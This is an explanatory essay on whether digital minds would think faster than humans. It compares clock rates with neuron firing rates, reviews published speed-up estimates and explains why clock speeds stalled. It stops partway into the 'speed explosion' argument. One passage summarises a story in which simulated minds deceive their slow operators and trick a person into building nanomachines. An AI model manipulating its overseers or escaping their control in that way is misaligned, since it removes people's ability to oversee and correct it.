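# Whether Digital Minds Would Think Faster Than Humans, Given That Processor Clock Speeds Have Stalled

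## Clock rates, firing rates and what "thinking faster" means

Digital minds are minds that run on computer hardware, and many people who write about them expect them to think far faster than humans. Much of that expectation comes from comparing the speed of chips and neurons. A computer chip's circuits cycle billions of times a second, while a neuron, the signalling cell of the brain, fires at most a few hundred times a second, a difference of about ten million times. However, clock rates have barely risen since the mid-2000s, and a clock cycle is a much smaller event than a thought. Estimates of how fast AI thinks vary widely. In *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, the AI researcher Ege Erdil concluded that the language models of the day did not think faster than people in any meaningful sense. An engineer who replied beneath the essay calculated that dedicated hardware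 could run a brain-like network one to two million times faster than the brain. Erdil was considering existing machines, while the engineer was considering machines that could be built, and they also meant different things by "faster".

### The clock in a chip

A transistor is an electrical switch with no moving parts. A voltage on one terminal controls whether current can flow between two others. Engineers wire a few transistors together to make a logic gate, which turns one or more input bits into an output bit, and wire logic gates together into circuits that add, compare or multiply. After a gate's input changes, its output takes from picoseconds (trillionths of a second) to a few nanoseconds (billionths) to settle, and these delays add up along a chain of gates.

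Chips have clocks because of these delays. Signals that enter different chains together come out at different times, and a circuit that read them too early would pick up a mixture of old and new values. Designers therefore put small storage elements between the chains and send them all the same signal, a voltage that alternates between high and low at a steady rate. At each tick, the storage elements capture whatever has reached them and pass it to the next chain. One full alternation is a clock cycle, and the clock rate is the number of cycles per second. The cycle has to last longer than the slowest chain takes to settle. Designers can shorten it by using faster transistors or by splitting the work into shorter chains, though with shorter chains each cycle does less work.

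Clock rate is a poor guide to speed, even between two chips. Intel's 8080 processor of the 1970s ran at 2 megahertz (two million cycles a second) and Motorola's 6800 at 1 megahertz, but they did similar amounts of work in the same time because the 8080 needed more cycles for each instruction.

Today's processors have clock rates of about 1 to 6 gigahertz (billion cycles per second). Intel (2024) announced a desktop processor that reaches 6.2 gigahertz, a record at the time, and AMD's comparable chips reach 5.7, according to Hardwareluxx's *AMD Zen 6*. The graphics processors (GPUs) that run most AI have lower clock rates. Erdil gives 1.41 gigahertz for Nvidia's A100. At 1 gigahertz, a cycle lasts one nanosecond, in which light travels 30 centimetres, and at 6.2 gigahertz light travels less than 5 centimetres per cycle.

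### The pulse of a neuron

A resting neuron has a voltage of about −70 millivolts across its membrane. Signals from other neurons push the voltage up or down. If it reaches roughly −55 millivolts, channels in the membrane open, sodium ions rush in, and the voltage rises sharply and falls back within a millisecond or two. This pulse, called an action potential or spike, is all-or-nothing. It travels down the axon, the cell's output fibre, to contact points called synapses, where it usually triggers the release of chemicals that slightly raise or lower the voltage of the next cells.

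After a spike, a neuron needs a few milliseconds to recover. In *Neuron firing rates in humans*, AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, infers from these recovery times that neurons generally cannot fire more than 250 to 1,000 times a second. Direct measurements fit that range. Wang, Ke and colleagues (2016), in *Firing Frequency Maxima of Fast-Spiking Neurons in Human, Monkey, and Mouse Neocortex*, tested 92 fast-spiking cells, a type that inhibits its neighbours, in slices of brain tissue that surgeons had removed from 24 patients. They applied increasing current until the cells' spikes began to fail. The cells' top rate averaged 338 spikes a second over half a second, or 453 when calculated from the shortest gap between two spikes. The fastest cell sustained about 640.

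Ordinary activity is far slower. AI Impacts estimates that the average human neuron fires 0.1 to 2 spikes a second. It based this on the brain's energy supply, which appears to allow a neuron in the neocortex, the folded outer layer, about 0.16 spikes a second. The neocortex fills some 80% of the brain's volume but uses only 44% of its energy, so if energy use scales with volume times firing rate, the brain-wide average is 0.16 × 0.8 / 0.44, or about 0.29. AI Impacts has little confidence in this rough calculation, but electrode recordings from living human cortex give similar numbers. *Functional Characterization of Human Pluripotent Stem Cell-Derived Models of the Brain* cites averages of 0.1 to 1.4 spikes a second as typical, with some studies reporting 4 to 7.

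The ratio of clock rate to firing rate therefore depends heavily on which firing rate is used. One gigahertz divided by 100 spikes a second gives the familiar ten million. The peak rate that Wang and colleagues measured lowers the ratio to three million, and the energy-based average for the neocortex raises it to six billion. The low averages are the wrong choice for a question about speed, because they reflect how often a neuron has something to signal and how much energy the brain can spare. A neuron that fires every six seconds can still react to its inputs within milliseconds. In *Physical principles for scalable neural recording*, Marblestone, Zamft and colleagues (2013) worked out what it would take to record every neuron in a mouse brain. They chose 1,000 samples per neuron per second, partly because millisecond-scale spike timing matters to how networks function. If the brain has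 anything like a clock cycle, a millisecond is a reasonable estimate of its length, which would make a 1-gigahertz chip's clock a million times faster.

Signals also take time to travel between brain regions. Lemaréchal, Jedynak and colleagues (2022), in *A brain atlas of axonal and synaptic delays*, used recordings from 780 epilepsy patients who had electrodes implanted before surgery. A brief current at one electrode evokes a response at others, and the researchers fitted a model to some 774,000 such responses to separate travel time from the time the receiving tissue takes to react. In patients older than 15, the median speed between regions of the cortex was 3.9 metres a second and the median delay was 10.2 milliseconds. Speeds vary widely, however. Romero-Santiago, Yáñez-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *White matter conduction in the human brain is mostly slow*, measured four large fibre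 bundles in 17 people and found mainly slow connections alongside a few very fast ones. *Distribution of axon diameters in cortical white matter* reports that cortical axons in monkeys conduct at up to 27 metres a second, and puts the longest human fibres at about 15 centimetres. A pulse would need 38 milliseconds to cover that distance at the human median speed and just under 6 at the monkeys' maximum.

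An electrical signal in a copper wire covers 15 centimetres in about a nanosecond, so the speed gap between wires and axons is at least as wide as the gap in switching speed. The very thin wires inside a chip are slower because they have higher resistance. Thicker axons would be faster, but Scientific American's *The Physical Limits to Genius* reports that doubling an axon's width doubles its energy use and speeds up its pulses by only about 40%.

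### Latency, throughput and serial depth

Fast parts do not guarantee a fast result, because some work can be split up and some cannot. Suppose a loaf of bread takes 15 minutes to mix, two hours to rise and 45 minutes to bake. Each step needs the result of the one before, so the loaf takes three hours, and a second baker would not shorten that. A thousand bakers with a thousand ovens can make a thousand loaves in the same three hours. Their throughput, the work done per unit of time, is more than 300 loaves an hour, but their latency, the time from the start of one job to its end, is still three hours. A customer who wants a single loaf soon would do better with one baker who can do every step in half the time, even though that baker makes less than one loaf an hour.

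Mixing, rising and baking one loaf are serial steps, which must happen in order, while the thousand loaves are parallel work, which can be done at the same time. The serial depth of a job is the number of steps that must happen in order no matter how much hardware or how many bakers you add, so one loaf has a serial depth of three.

Language models show the same split. They read and write text in tokens, units of roughly three quarters of an English word, and usually produce one token per forward pass, a single run through the network from input to output. Each new token depends on all the earlier ones, so a 1,000-token answer takes 1,000 forward passes in sequence. Erdil estimated that a large model on A100-class hardware, used efficiently, needs about 20 milliseconds per pass. At that rate, the model produces 50 tokens a second and the answer takes 20 seconds. But the hardware can process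 many requests in the same 20 milliseconds. If it handles 100 at once, throughput rises to 5,000 tokens a second, while each user still receives 50. Adding machines to serve more users would raise total throughput further without changing how long each user waits.

The brain has about 86 billion neurons, each slow, all working at once. Erdil puts its throughput at the equivalent of about 10^15 arithmetic operations a second, similar to one Nvidia H100 GPU. Marblestone and colleagues cite another estimate, using a different definition, of at least 10^17, and warn against taking the analogy with digital computers literally. By either estimate, the brain's total throughput is high even though its individual neurons are slow. A chip's faster components therefore help most on tasks limited by the number of steps that must be done one after another.

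### Four meanings of "thinking speed"

Component speed is the rate at which the smallest parts operate, in clock cycles or spikes per second. The ten-million figure is based on component speed, which is the easiest of the four quantities to look up.

Serial steps per second are a better measure of how quickly a chain of reasoning can advance, provided the step is specified. Erdil's language model completes 50 forward passes a second. Each pass contains about 200 matrix multiplications in a row, so the model also completes about 10,000 serial multiplications a second. Neither a forward pass nor a matrix multiplication corresponds closely to one neuron exciting another, and a ratio between unlike steps can be almost any size, depending on which steps are chosen.

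Measuring output in words or tokens per second avoids that difficulty because people produce words too. People converse at about 100 to 300 words a minute, according to *Enabling Physical AI through Biological Principles* (2025), while a model generating 50 tokens a second produces about 2,200 words a minute. By this measure, the model is roughly ten times faster than a person. Comparing clock rate with firing rate would make the same hardware appear millions of times faster.

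The time needed to finish a task at a given quality is usually what matters in practice, and a machine can be slower by this measure even if it is ahead on every other. In 1997 IBM's supercomputer Deep Blue was about as strong as the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. A commenter on Erdil's essay points out that chess programs on home computers could also match the best humans that year, but only with orders of magnitude more thinking time. Those computers were slower at equal quality of play, even though they had far faster components than a brain and examined far more positions per second. By contrast, computers multiply two large numbers at least ten billion times faster than people do. A speed-up factor, meaning how many times faster than a person a system does the same cognitive work, therefore applies to a particular task and cannot safely be assumed for another.

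Some writers also apply "faster" to whole populations. Erdil estimates that all humans together perform 8 × 10^24 arithmetic operations per second. He suggests that if all AIs together performed orders of magnitude more, there would be a good case for calling their cognition faster in an important sense. This measures total throughput, which could be high even if every individual AI were slow to answer.

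A digital mind might do a year's work in a day. Whether that day would feel like a year to it, if it felt like anything, depends on what one believes about consciousness, but the speed-up factor is the same either way.

### Emulations and learned systems

The term "digital mind" can mean two different things. One is a whole brain emulation, a simulation of a particular brain detailed enough to reproduce its behaviour. Nobody has yet emulated a human brain. The other is a learned system, such as a language model, which acquires its abilities by training on data rather than by copying a particular brain.

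For an emulation, the four kinds of speed largely increase together. The simulation has to go through the same events in the same order as the original brain, so each simulated second takes a more or less fixed amount of computing. If the hardware simulates one second of brain activity in half a second, the emulated person speaks, decides and finishes mental work at twice the human rate, and the quality stays the same because the mind is the same. A single number can therefore describe its speed, at least until it has to wait for something in the outside world. The open question is how quickly hardware can complete this known kind of work.

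A learned system is not a copy of a particular brain, so there is no original to compare its speed with. It may answer in a single forward pass a question that would take a person minutes, or write thousands of tokens on a problem that a person solves at a glance. Its developers can also trade quality for speed. A model with fewer layers (the successive stages of the network) produces each token sooner but tends to write worse. Comparing such a system's speed with a person's therefore requires knowing both how many tokens it produces per second and how many it needs to do a job as well as a person would. The second number varies by job and by model.

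## The argument from the frequency gap, and the estimates it has produced

The best-known estimates of how fast a digital mind would think use neither tokens per second nor tokens per job. Their authors start from the components and reason upward, usually along these lines:

1. The components of a chip are about ten million times faster than neurons.
2. A digital mind needs about as many serial steps per thought as a brain does, or not many more.
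3. Its hardware can carry out those steps at close to component speed.
4. So a digital mind thinks faster than a person by a large factor.

Statement 4 follows if the other three hold. Anyone can check premise 1 against a chip's data sheet and a physiology textbook, and nearly everyone who makes the argument states it. They often leave out premises 2 and 3, although the estimated speedup depends on them.

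A neuron that fires 100 times a second leaves 10 milliseconds between spikes, so a thought lasting one second has room for about 100 spikes in a row. Suppose a digital mind also needs 100 serial steps for that thought, and its chip completes one step per cycle at 1 gigahertz. The thought then takes 100 nanoseconds, and the mind is ten million times faster than the brain. If reproducing each spike takes a thousand steps, the factor drops to 10,000. If each of those steps also takes a thousand cycles, because the chip has to fetch data from memory before it can go on, the thought takes a tenth of a second and the factor is ten. In general:

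speed-up factor = frequency gap ÷ (digital steps per neural step × clock cycles per digital step)

Critics dispute different terms of this formula. The end of clock-rate growth bears on premise 1, but it mainly limits how much the lead over neurons can grow, since chips that stay at a few gigahertz keep the lead they already have. Neuroscientists who point out that a neuron does much more than switch on and off dispute premise 2, because a complicated cell takes more steps to imitate. Engineers who point to the time spent moving data, or to the difficulty of removing heat, dispute premise 3. Erdil's *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* challenges premises 2 and 3 together. The objection that a fast mind would still have to wait for experiments is compatible with the whole argument and concerns only how much the speed would be worth.

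### Signal speed: one to four million

K. Eric Drexler, the engineer who popularised the idea of nanotechnology, gave an early version of the argument in *Engines of Creation* (1986). He compared synapses with electronic switches, and nerve signals with electrical ones. Nerve signals travel at under 100 metres a second, and electrical signals travel about a million times faster. The gap in switching speed was even larger, so Drexler took signal speed as the limit and concluded that a brain-like electronic device would work about a million times faster than a brain. He called the comparison crude, and noted that a synapse is more complex than a switch because its structure changes as the brain learns.

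Later writers changed the inputs slightly. If signals travel at 200 million metres a second in a computer, about two thirds of the speed of light, and at 100 metres a second in a fast axon, the ratio is two million. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compared axons at 120 metres a second with light at 300 million, which gives a ratio of 2.5 million. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the book, puts the ratio at about two million. A biologist's hostile blog post, *and everyone gets a robot pony* (2012), quotes a version that puts axons at 75 metres a second or less. Dividing the speed of light by 75 gives four million.

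These ratios also depend on which biological speed is used, and all of them use the speed of fast axons. Lemaréchal and colleagues measured a median speed of 3.9 metres a second between regions of the human cortex, which would raise the ratio from two million to about 50 million.

The size of the machine matters as much as signal speed, because a signal's travel time also depends on distance. A pulse at 100 metres a second crosses a 15-centimetre brain fibre in 1.5 milliseconds. In a computer of the same size, a signal at 200 million metres a second makes the trip two million times faster. In a computer that fills a hall, with parts 150 metres apart, the signal takes 0.75 microseconds and the advantage falls to 2,000 times. These figures also leave out the time the hardware spends between receiving one signal and sending the next. They therefore give an upper limit on how fast a machine of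 a given size and layout can think, and its actual speed may be much lower.

The biologist's complaint in *and everyone gets a robot pony* was mostly about whether a human brain can be scanned and emulated. The post argues that biologists cannot record the complete state of a single cell, or model a nematode worm with its 959 cells, so philosophers and computer scientists have no grounds for assuming a scanned human brain. If this is right, there may never be an emulation to run fast, but the ratio of signal speeds in wires and axons stays the same. The objection also doesn't apply to learned systems, which need no scan.

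### Heat: another route to a million

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, has used the speed argument for three decades. His early essay *Staring into the Singularity*, which Papworth quotes on her blog, added a feedback loop in which ever-faster AIs speed up their own hardware. In a book chapter on AI and global risk, Yudkowsky (2006) noted that the fastest neurons fire about 1,000 times a second and the fastest axons conduct signals at 150 metres a second, half a millionth of the speed of light. He then made a separate argument based on energy.

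Erasing one bit of information at room temperature must release at least 0.003 attojoules of heat (an attojoule is a billionth of a billionth of a joule). Yudkowsky put the heat from one synaptic operation at about 15,000 attojoules, five million times that minimum. A machine that could do the same operations near the minimum could do them more than a million times as often without giving off more heat than a brain. He concluded that physics allows a brain-sized device that thinks a million times faster than a person, at ordinary temperatures and without exotic kinds of computing. Such a mind would do a year's thinking every 31 seconds. In one of his scenarios, an AI orders custom proteins from a laboratory, and the week it waits for them is equivalent to more than 19,000 years of its own time.

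Yudkowsky repeated the heat argument in *True Sources of Disagreement* (2008), where a commenter pointed out that the minimum heat applies only to irreversible operations, which destroy information. A reversible operation can in principle release almost no heat, so the estimate of a million might be too low.

A more important correction lowers the estimate. The calculation treats one synaptic operation as equal to one one-bit operation, which is premise 2 in another form. A synapse has a graded effect on the next cell, and its strength changes with use, so imitating it takes more than one bit. If it took a thousand one-bit operations, the estimate would fall from five million to 5,000. Existing chips also release far more heat per operation than the minimum. The argument is good evidence that very fast minds are physically possible, but much weaker evidence about the speed of any mind that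 people could build.

Energy may also explain why brains are slow. Jacob Cannell accepts that the brain is a million times slower than digital computers but thinks its slow speed is probably efficient. A brain runs on about 20 watts, so a machine that used the same energy per operation and ran a million times faster would need 20 megawatts. In the comments on *contra yudkowsky on ai doom*, one reader replied that a superintelligence could build a brain the size of a factory. The power is available, since large AI data centres already draw more than 100 megawatts. But spreading a mind through a factory lengthens its wires, and at 150 metres the signal-speed advantage falls to the factor of 2,000 calculated above.

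### Half a billion years in three days

Yudkowsky's most extreme figure comes from a short story, *That Alien Message* (2008), in which simulated humans live through half a billion years while three days pass for the aliens running the simulation. The stars begin to flicker in a pattern that encodes a series of pictures, sent one frame every ten years. Humanity, whose average IQ in the story is 140, works out from the pictures that it is living in a simulation, and that the aliens running it are slow and not very intelligent. People study the aliens' psychology, talk their way onto the aliens' internet and trick a stranger there into mixing the vials that produce the first nanomachines.

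The ratio is about 60 billion to one, so the ten years between frames shrink to five milliseconds. Readers sometimes treat the story as a picture of how an AI would experience dealing with people, and it works well for that. But it has no value as an estimate, because Yudkowsky gives no hardware arithmetic for the ratio, which is 6,000 times larger than the frequency gap. A mind on a 1-gigahertz chip could reach that ratio only by thinking in far fewer serial steps than a brain does. The story's stated moral is about how much a good enough reasoner could infer from very little data.

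### Bostrom's ten million and his ten thousand

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* brought the frequency gap to a wide audience. He compared neurons, which fire at most about 200 times a second, with processors that run at about 2 gigahertz, a ten-million-fold difference. Speed is one of several advantages he lists for digital minds over biological ones, along with better memory, room for more components than a skull can hold, and the ability to be copied and edited.

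Earlier in the same chapter, Bostrom defines a "speed superintelligence" as a system that can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster. His examples use speedups smaller than ten million. *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024) reproduces the passage, in which a brain emulation running at 10,000 times human speed reads a book in a few seconds and writes a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times human speed, it does a thousand years of intellectual work in a working day.

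The sums are roughly right. Five hours at 10,000 times human speed come to 50,000 hours, or nearly six years without sleep, and eight hours at a million times come to just over 900 years. His example of a dropped teacup, which the fast mind watches fall for several hours, overstates the time. A cup takes under half a second to fall one metre, which would feel like 75 minutes at 10,000 times human speed.

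Bostrom offers these factors as illustrations and calculates neither from the ten-million-fold ratio between the components. In a shorter text, he writes that an artificial neuron can operate a million times faster than a biological one, which is a tenth of that ratio. He adds that better architectures and learning algorithms may matter even more than speed.

The outside world would seem very slow to such a mind. Bostrom suggests that the mind might cope partly by being very small or by living in a virtual environment, where events can happen as fast as it thinks.

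### The allowance of a thousand

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, make premise 2 explicit. Transistors can switch billions of times a second, they write, while even unusually fast neurons spike about a hundred times, a ratio of roughly ten million. If it takes a thousand transistor operations to do the work of one spike, a machine on present hardware could still do human-quality thinking 10,000 times faster than a human.

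*How smart could a superintelligence get?*, part of the book's online supplement, explains the figure of a thousand. Yudkowsky and Soares first imagine a deliberately naive device in which many transistors record which of a brain's neurons are firing and hard-wired circuits work out which will fire next. This device would run at transistor speed, but they doubt that it would think, because real spikes differ in shape and timing and a device with fixed wiring could not learn. They therefore suppose that hundreds of transistors represent each neuron's state and must change a thousand times in a row during every spike, because the pulse meets 999 interactions and each affects the next. They call this assumption very generous to the brain.

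The allowance covers only the passage of a spike, not the computation that determines whether a neuron fires. Yudkowsky and Soares say that scientists have no agreed figure for that computation, but they would be surprised if it needed well over a thousand transistor switches in series, since biological computation tends to be parallel. If it needed a thousand on top of those allowed for the spike, the estimated speed advantage would fall from 10,000-fold to 5,000-fold.

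Yudkowsky and Soares are counting serial depth, the number of operations that must happen one after another, and parallel operations don't add to it. People who make the common objection that simulating a neuron takes far more than a thousand operations miss this distinction. The estimate is even somewhat conservative. It allows about one transistor operation per nanosecond, which is a full clock cycle at 1 gigahertz, but a signal passes through a whole chain of transistors in one cycle, so a thousand sequential switches would take fewer than a thousand cycles.

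The case for premise 3 is weaker. The thousand operations take a microsecond only if every neuron has its own circuits and every signal is already where the next circuit needs it. Nobody has built such a machine on the scale of a human brain. The chips that run today's AI share their circuits among many calculations and keep most of a model's data in separate memory, so "existing hardware" in this argument refers only to the transistors, not to how they are arranged.

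Yudkowsky and Soares describe the figure of a thousand as an illustration of what is physically possible, not a prediction of how many operations a full simulation of a neuron would take. Elsewhere in the supplement, in *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, they cite the result when they say that machines would likely think "at least 10,000 times faster" than humans on existing hardware. There they treat the illustration as a minimum without giving new evidence for the figure.

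The estimated speedup depends on the allowance chosen. With a gap of ten million, an allowance of ten gives a speedup of a million, a thousand gives 10,000, a million gives ten, and ten million gives no speedup at all. If the brain's basic step lasts one millisecond rather than ten, the gap shrinks to a million, and an allowance of a thousand gives a speedup of only 1,000. The economist Robin Hanson allows 10,000 cycles per firing and still gets a million, because he counts cycles of the fastest known circuits. Nobody has measured the allowance for thinking in general, so each of these estimates rests on a guess about it.

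For particular tasks, we can calculate the allowance by dividing the frequency gap by the computer's actual speed advantage, and the results vary enormously. In multiplication, the computer's ten-billion-fold lead is a thousand times larger than the frequency gap. This puts the allowance below one thousandth, because a brain doing long multiplication takes many more serial steps than a circuit designed for it. Yudkowsky and Soares mention calculators as support for their view, and they are right about arithmetic. But for the home computers that were slower than Kasparov at chess in 1997, the allowance was larger than the frequency gap itself. Better programs have since reversed that result. The allowance depends on the method as well as the hardware, so it can fall a long way even when clock rates don't rise.

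### Starting from output instead

A few writers avoid the problem by looking at what AI systems produce. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, expects powerful AI to take in information and act at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. He bases this on the systems of the time, which could read a page in a couple of seconds and write one in about 20 seconds. The computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt likewise counted words per minute for his forecast of AI in 2030.

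If a page is 500 words, Amodei's figures come to 15,000 words a minute for reading and 1,500 for writing. People read at around 250 words a minute, so the model reads about 60 times faster. It writes about 40 times faster than someone typing 40 words a minute, but only five to fifteen times faster than people talk. His range summarizes these ratios fairly. He also reports that the slowdown from larger models and the speedup from better chips had so far roughly cancelled out.

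Amodei's top figure is 100,000 times smaller than the frequency gap and 100 times smaller than Yudkowsky and Soares's figure of 10,000. The estimates can all be true, because Amodei describes what one kind of AI does on the machines companies have bought, while Yudkowsky and Soares describe what transistors could do in a machine designed for speed. Amodei's method is safer for forecasting the next few years because it needs none of the three premises. A measured output already reflects how many steps the model takes and how long the hardware spends on each.

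It needs a different assumption, that a page from the model is worth as much as a page from a person. Amodei stipulates this by defining powerful AI as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields. For real systems, the assumption has to be checked task by task. If a model writes 40 times as fast as a person but produces 20 pages of working for every page it hands over, its advantage falls to about two times, although a person would also spend time thinking before typing.

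Amodei has given different numbers. In a later essay, *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he repeats the range of 10 to 100. He then asks readers to imagine a country of 50 million AI geniuses. Because AI systems can operate hundreds of times faster than humans, he writes, this country can take ten cognitive actions for each one of ours. At ten times human speed, the country would finish a year's worth of human-speed work in about five weeks, and at 300 times, in a little over a day.

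| Author | Year | Speed-up factor | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drexler | 1986 | about 1 million | Electrical signals against nerve signals |
| Yudkowsky | 2006 | 1 million | Physical limits, including heat per operation |
| Yudkowsky, *That Alien Message* | 2008 | about 60 billion | Fiction, with no hardware calculation |
| Bostrom | 2014 | 10 million | Components only: 2 gigahertz against 200 spikes a second |
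| Bostrom | 2014 | 2 to 2.5 million | Signals only: speed of light against 120 metres a second |
| Bostrom | 2014 | 10,000 and 1 million | Illustrations of a speed superintelligence |
| Amodei | 2024 | 10 to 100 | Observed reading and writing speeds of AI systems |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | 2025 | 10,000 | Frequency gap divided by an allowance of 1,000 |
| Amodei | 2026 | 10 to 100; also "hundreds" | Earlier range repeated; larger figure in a thought experiment |

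## Why clock speeds stopped rising, and what that changes

Bostrom's ten-million-fold figure assumes a processor that runs at 2 gigahertz. Intel passed that mark in August 2001, and its fastest desktop chip of 2024 ran about three times as fast. During the 1990s, clock rates roughly tripled every three or four years. That growth depended on shrinking transistors in a way that stopped working around 2005, when chips became too hot.

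### Dennard scaling

Transistors give off heat when they switch. *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (The Shape of Code, 2026) explains that a manufacturer that kept adding transistors to a chip would eventually melt it. In 1974, the engineer Robert Dennard and his colleagues showed that if the voltage falls in the same proportion as the transistors' dimensions, a chip can hold more and faster transistors without giving off more heat per unit of area. Engineers call this rule Dennard scaling.

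The National Research Council's *Dennard Scaling and Implications* (2012) works through the arithmetic. Suppose each new generation of chips divides every length and every voltage by a factor κ (kappa), typically about 1.4. A given area then holds κ² times as many transistors, or about twice as many. Each one switches in 1/κ of the time, so the clock can run κ times faster. Capacitance, the amount of charge a component stores per volt, also falls to 1/κ, because the parts are smaller and the wires shorter. The energy of one switch is proportional to capacitance times voltage squared, so it falls to 1/κ³. Each transistor switches κ times more often, which brings its power to 1/κ² of the old value, or about half. Twice as many transistors at half the power give off the same heat:

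power per area = transistors per area × capacitance × voltage² × clock rate = κ² × 1/κ × 1/κ² × κ = 1

By the mid-2000s, designers could no longer lower the supply voltage in step with transistor size, because current leaking through switched-off transistors wasted too much power. A transistor turns on when its control voltage passes a threshold, and designers who lower the supply voltage have to lower the threshold too, or the transistor switches slowly. But a little current still leaks through when the control voltage is below the threshold, and in an ideal transistor at room temperature, this leakage grows tenfold for every 60 millivolts taken off the threshold.

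With the voltage fixed, the third term in the formula becomes 1, and power per area grows by a factor of κ² with each generation. It doubles each time, so after five generations it is 32 times higher. Holding the clock rate steady as well only slows the growth.

| Change per generation (κ = 1.4) | Voltage falls with size | Voltage fixed | Voltage and clock fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per area | × 2 | × 2 | × 2 |
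| Capacitance per transistor | × 0.7 | × 0.7 | × 0.7 |
| Voltage squared | × 0.5 | × 1 | × 1 |
| Clock rate | × 1.4 | × 1.4 | × 1 |
| Power per area | × 1 | × 2 | × 1.4 |

The last column shows why clock rates did not start rising again once designers had adjusted to the problem. Even at a constant clock rate, each generation runs hotter than the last unless designers find another way to save power, such as lowering the voltage slightly further or switching off idle parts of the chip.

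### From 740 kilohertz to 3.8 gigahertz

In 1971, the first single-chip microprocessor, Intel's 4004, ran at up to 740 kilohertz, according to Danowitz, Kelley and colleagues in *CPU DB*. By late 2004, Intel's fastest Pentium 4 ran at 3.8 gigahertz, about 5,000 times as fast.

Hrishikesh, Jouppi and colleagues (2002) found in *The Optimal Logic Depth Per Pipeline Stage is 6 to 8 FO4* that the clock rates of Intel's processors had risen about 60-fold in twelve years, or nearly 40% a year. Smaller, faster transistors contributed a factor of eight. The other factor of seven came from deeper pipelines, in which designers split the work into more and shorter chains of gates, each taking one clock cycle. Dennard's rule allows the clock rate to rise only as much as transistor speed does, so the extra factor of seven added heat. This helps explain why power per area kept rising even in years when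 voltages were still falling.

Pipelining was also close to its limit. Hrishikesh and colleagues simulated a high-performance processor with its work divided into longer or shorter stages. They measured each stage in units of the time a simple gate takes to drive four copies of itself, about 36 picoseconds in the technology they modelled. Programs that work on whole numbers ran fastest with a clock cycle of 7.8 units, or 281 picoseconds, which is a clock rate of 3.6 gigahertz. The storage elements between stages and small errors in the timing of the clock signal took up 1.8 units of each cycle, however short the stage was.

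A faster clock would have added little performance beyond that point. Processors predict which instructions they will need next, and a deeper pipeline discards more unfinished work when a prediction is wrong. In one of the simulations, which modeled a simpler processor, a 50% faster clock improved performance by only 9%.

Heat stopped the other source of growth at about the same time. In *The Free Lunch Is Over* (2004), the software engineer Herb Sutter told programmers that the trend before 2003 would have produced 10-gigahertz chips by early 2005. Instead, Intel postponed a 4-gigahertz chip in mid-2004 and cancelled it that autumn. Sutter blamed heat, power consumption and current leakage. The National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) gave power as the main reason for the stall.

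Forecasts were slow to reflect the stall. *Microprocessor Clock Speed, Hz, Logarithmic*, a chart that accompanies Ray Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), runs to 2016, but all its values from 2001 onward are speeds chipmakers hoped to reach, taken from a 2002 industry roadmap.

Manufacturers could still fit more transistors on a chip, and they used them to build several processors, called cores, side by side. Sutter's "free lunch" was the speed that old programs had gained from every new chip without any effort by their programmers. Extra cores did not speed up old programs in this way. Two 3-gigahertz cores are not equivalent to one 6-gigahertz core, because a program written as a single sequence of steps uses one core and leaves the other idle.

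Since then, clock rates have risen slowly, from 3.8 gigahertz in 2004 to Intel's 6.2 in 2024, or 2.5% a year. The chips that run AI have lower clock rates, such as 1.41 gigahertz for the A100, and some of their designers chose low rates deliberately. Norman Jouppi, one of the researchers who in 2002 had looked for the best clock rate, later led the design of Google's first AI chip, the TPU, which ran at 700 megahertz. A neural network requires an enormous number of multiplications that can be done at once, so a designer with a fixed power budget can do better with many slow multipliers than with a few fast ones.

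Serial speed, the rate at which a computer completes steps that depend on one another, has risen faster than clock speed. *A Look Back at Single-Threaded CPU Performance* (2012) compared benchmark results for programs that run as one sequence. Mainstream processors became about 4.6 times faster between 2004 and 2012, or 21% a year, while their clock speeds hardly changed. In the previous eight years, they had become 28 times faster. The author drew the trend line by eye, but it agrees with the National Research Council's figure of more than 50% a year for the period before 2004.

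The later gains came from doing more work in each cycle and from larger caches, the small, fast memories on the chip. Sutter noted that fetching data from main memory often took 10 to 50 times as long as fetching it from a cache, and a processor waiting for data gains nothing from a faster clock. The Shape of Code's *CPU frequency not relevant to SPEC benchmark performance* (2025) fitted a formula to benchmark results for processors running at 1.7 to 4.7 gigahertz. In the formula, doubling the clock rate raises the score by 15%, and doubling the rate at which memory delivers data raises it by 65%. Machines with faster memory tend to be better in other ways too, so the 65% may include the effects of some of those other improvements.

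### What the stall took away

If clock rates had kept growing by 40% a year after 2004, they would have multiplied by about 1,600 by 2026 and reached 6,200 gigahertz, a thousand times the rate of Intel's 2024 chip.

Clocks were never likely to reach 6,200 gigahertz. At that rate light travels about a twentieth of a millimetre per cycle, so a signal would need at least 200 cycles to cross a chip one centimetre wide. The 40% annual growth also included gains from deeper pipelines, which were nearly exhausted. Faster transistors alone had raised clock speeds eightfold in twelve years, or 19% a year, and at that pace clocks would have reached about 170 gigahertz by 2026. Transistors may have contributed more than this, because TU Wien's *CPU clock speed*, which compares the fastest chips of successive manufacturing generations, found that longer pipelines had no very pronounced effect. A reasonable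 estimate is that clock rates would be 30 times as high if Dennard scaling had continued, and possibly much higher.

The stall in clock speeds does not undermine the comparison between chips and neurons, because that comparison uses clock rates that chips reached more than twenty years ago.

The other claim, that the gap will no longer widen by itself, is correct. It matters most to people who think a digital mind needs many clock cycles to do the work of one spike. Someone who puts the number at ten million should expect no speed-up from today's chips. With clock speeds growing by 40% a year, that person could have expected digital minds to be 100 times faster than people within 14 years, but at 2.5% a year they would be only 1.4 times faster. Any large improvement now has to come from using fewer cycles per thought.

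### The speed explosion

One well-known argument did need hardware to keep getting faster. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers calls it the "speed explosion", to distinguish it from an intelligence explosion, in which each generation of machines designs a more intelligent one. Either can happen without the other, so machines could get faster without becoming more intelligent.

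Suppose that chip designers need two years of work to double the speed of computers, and that AIs as capable as human designers take over the job. The first doubling takes two years. The AIs run on the new chips, so they now think twice as fast and get through the next two years of work in one. The doubling after that takes six months, and the total time is:

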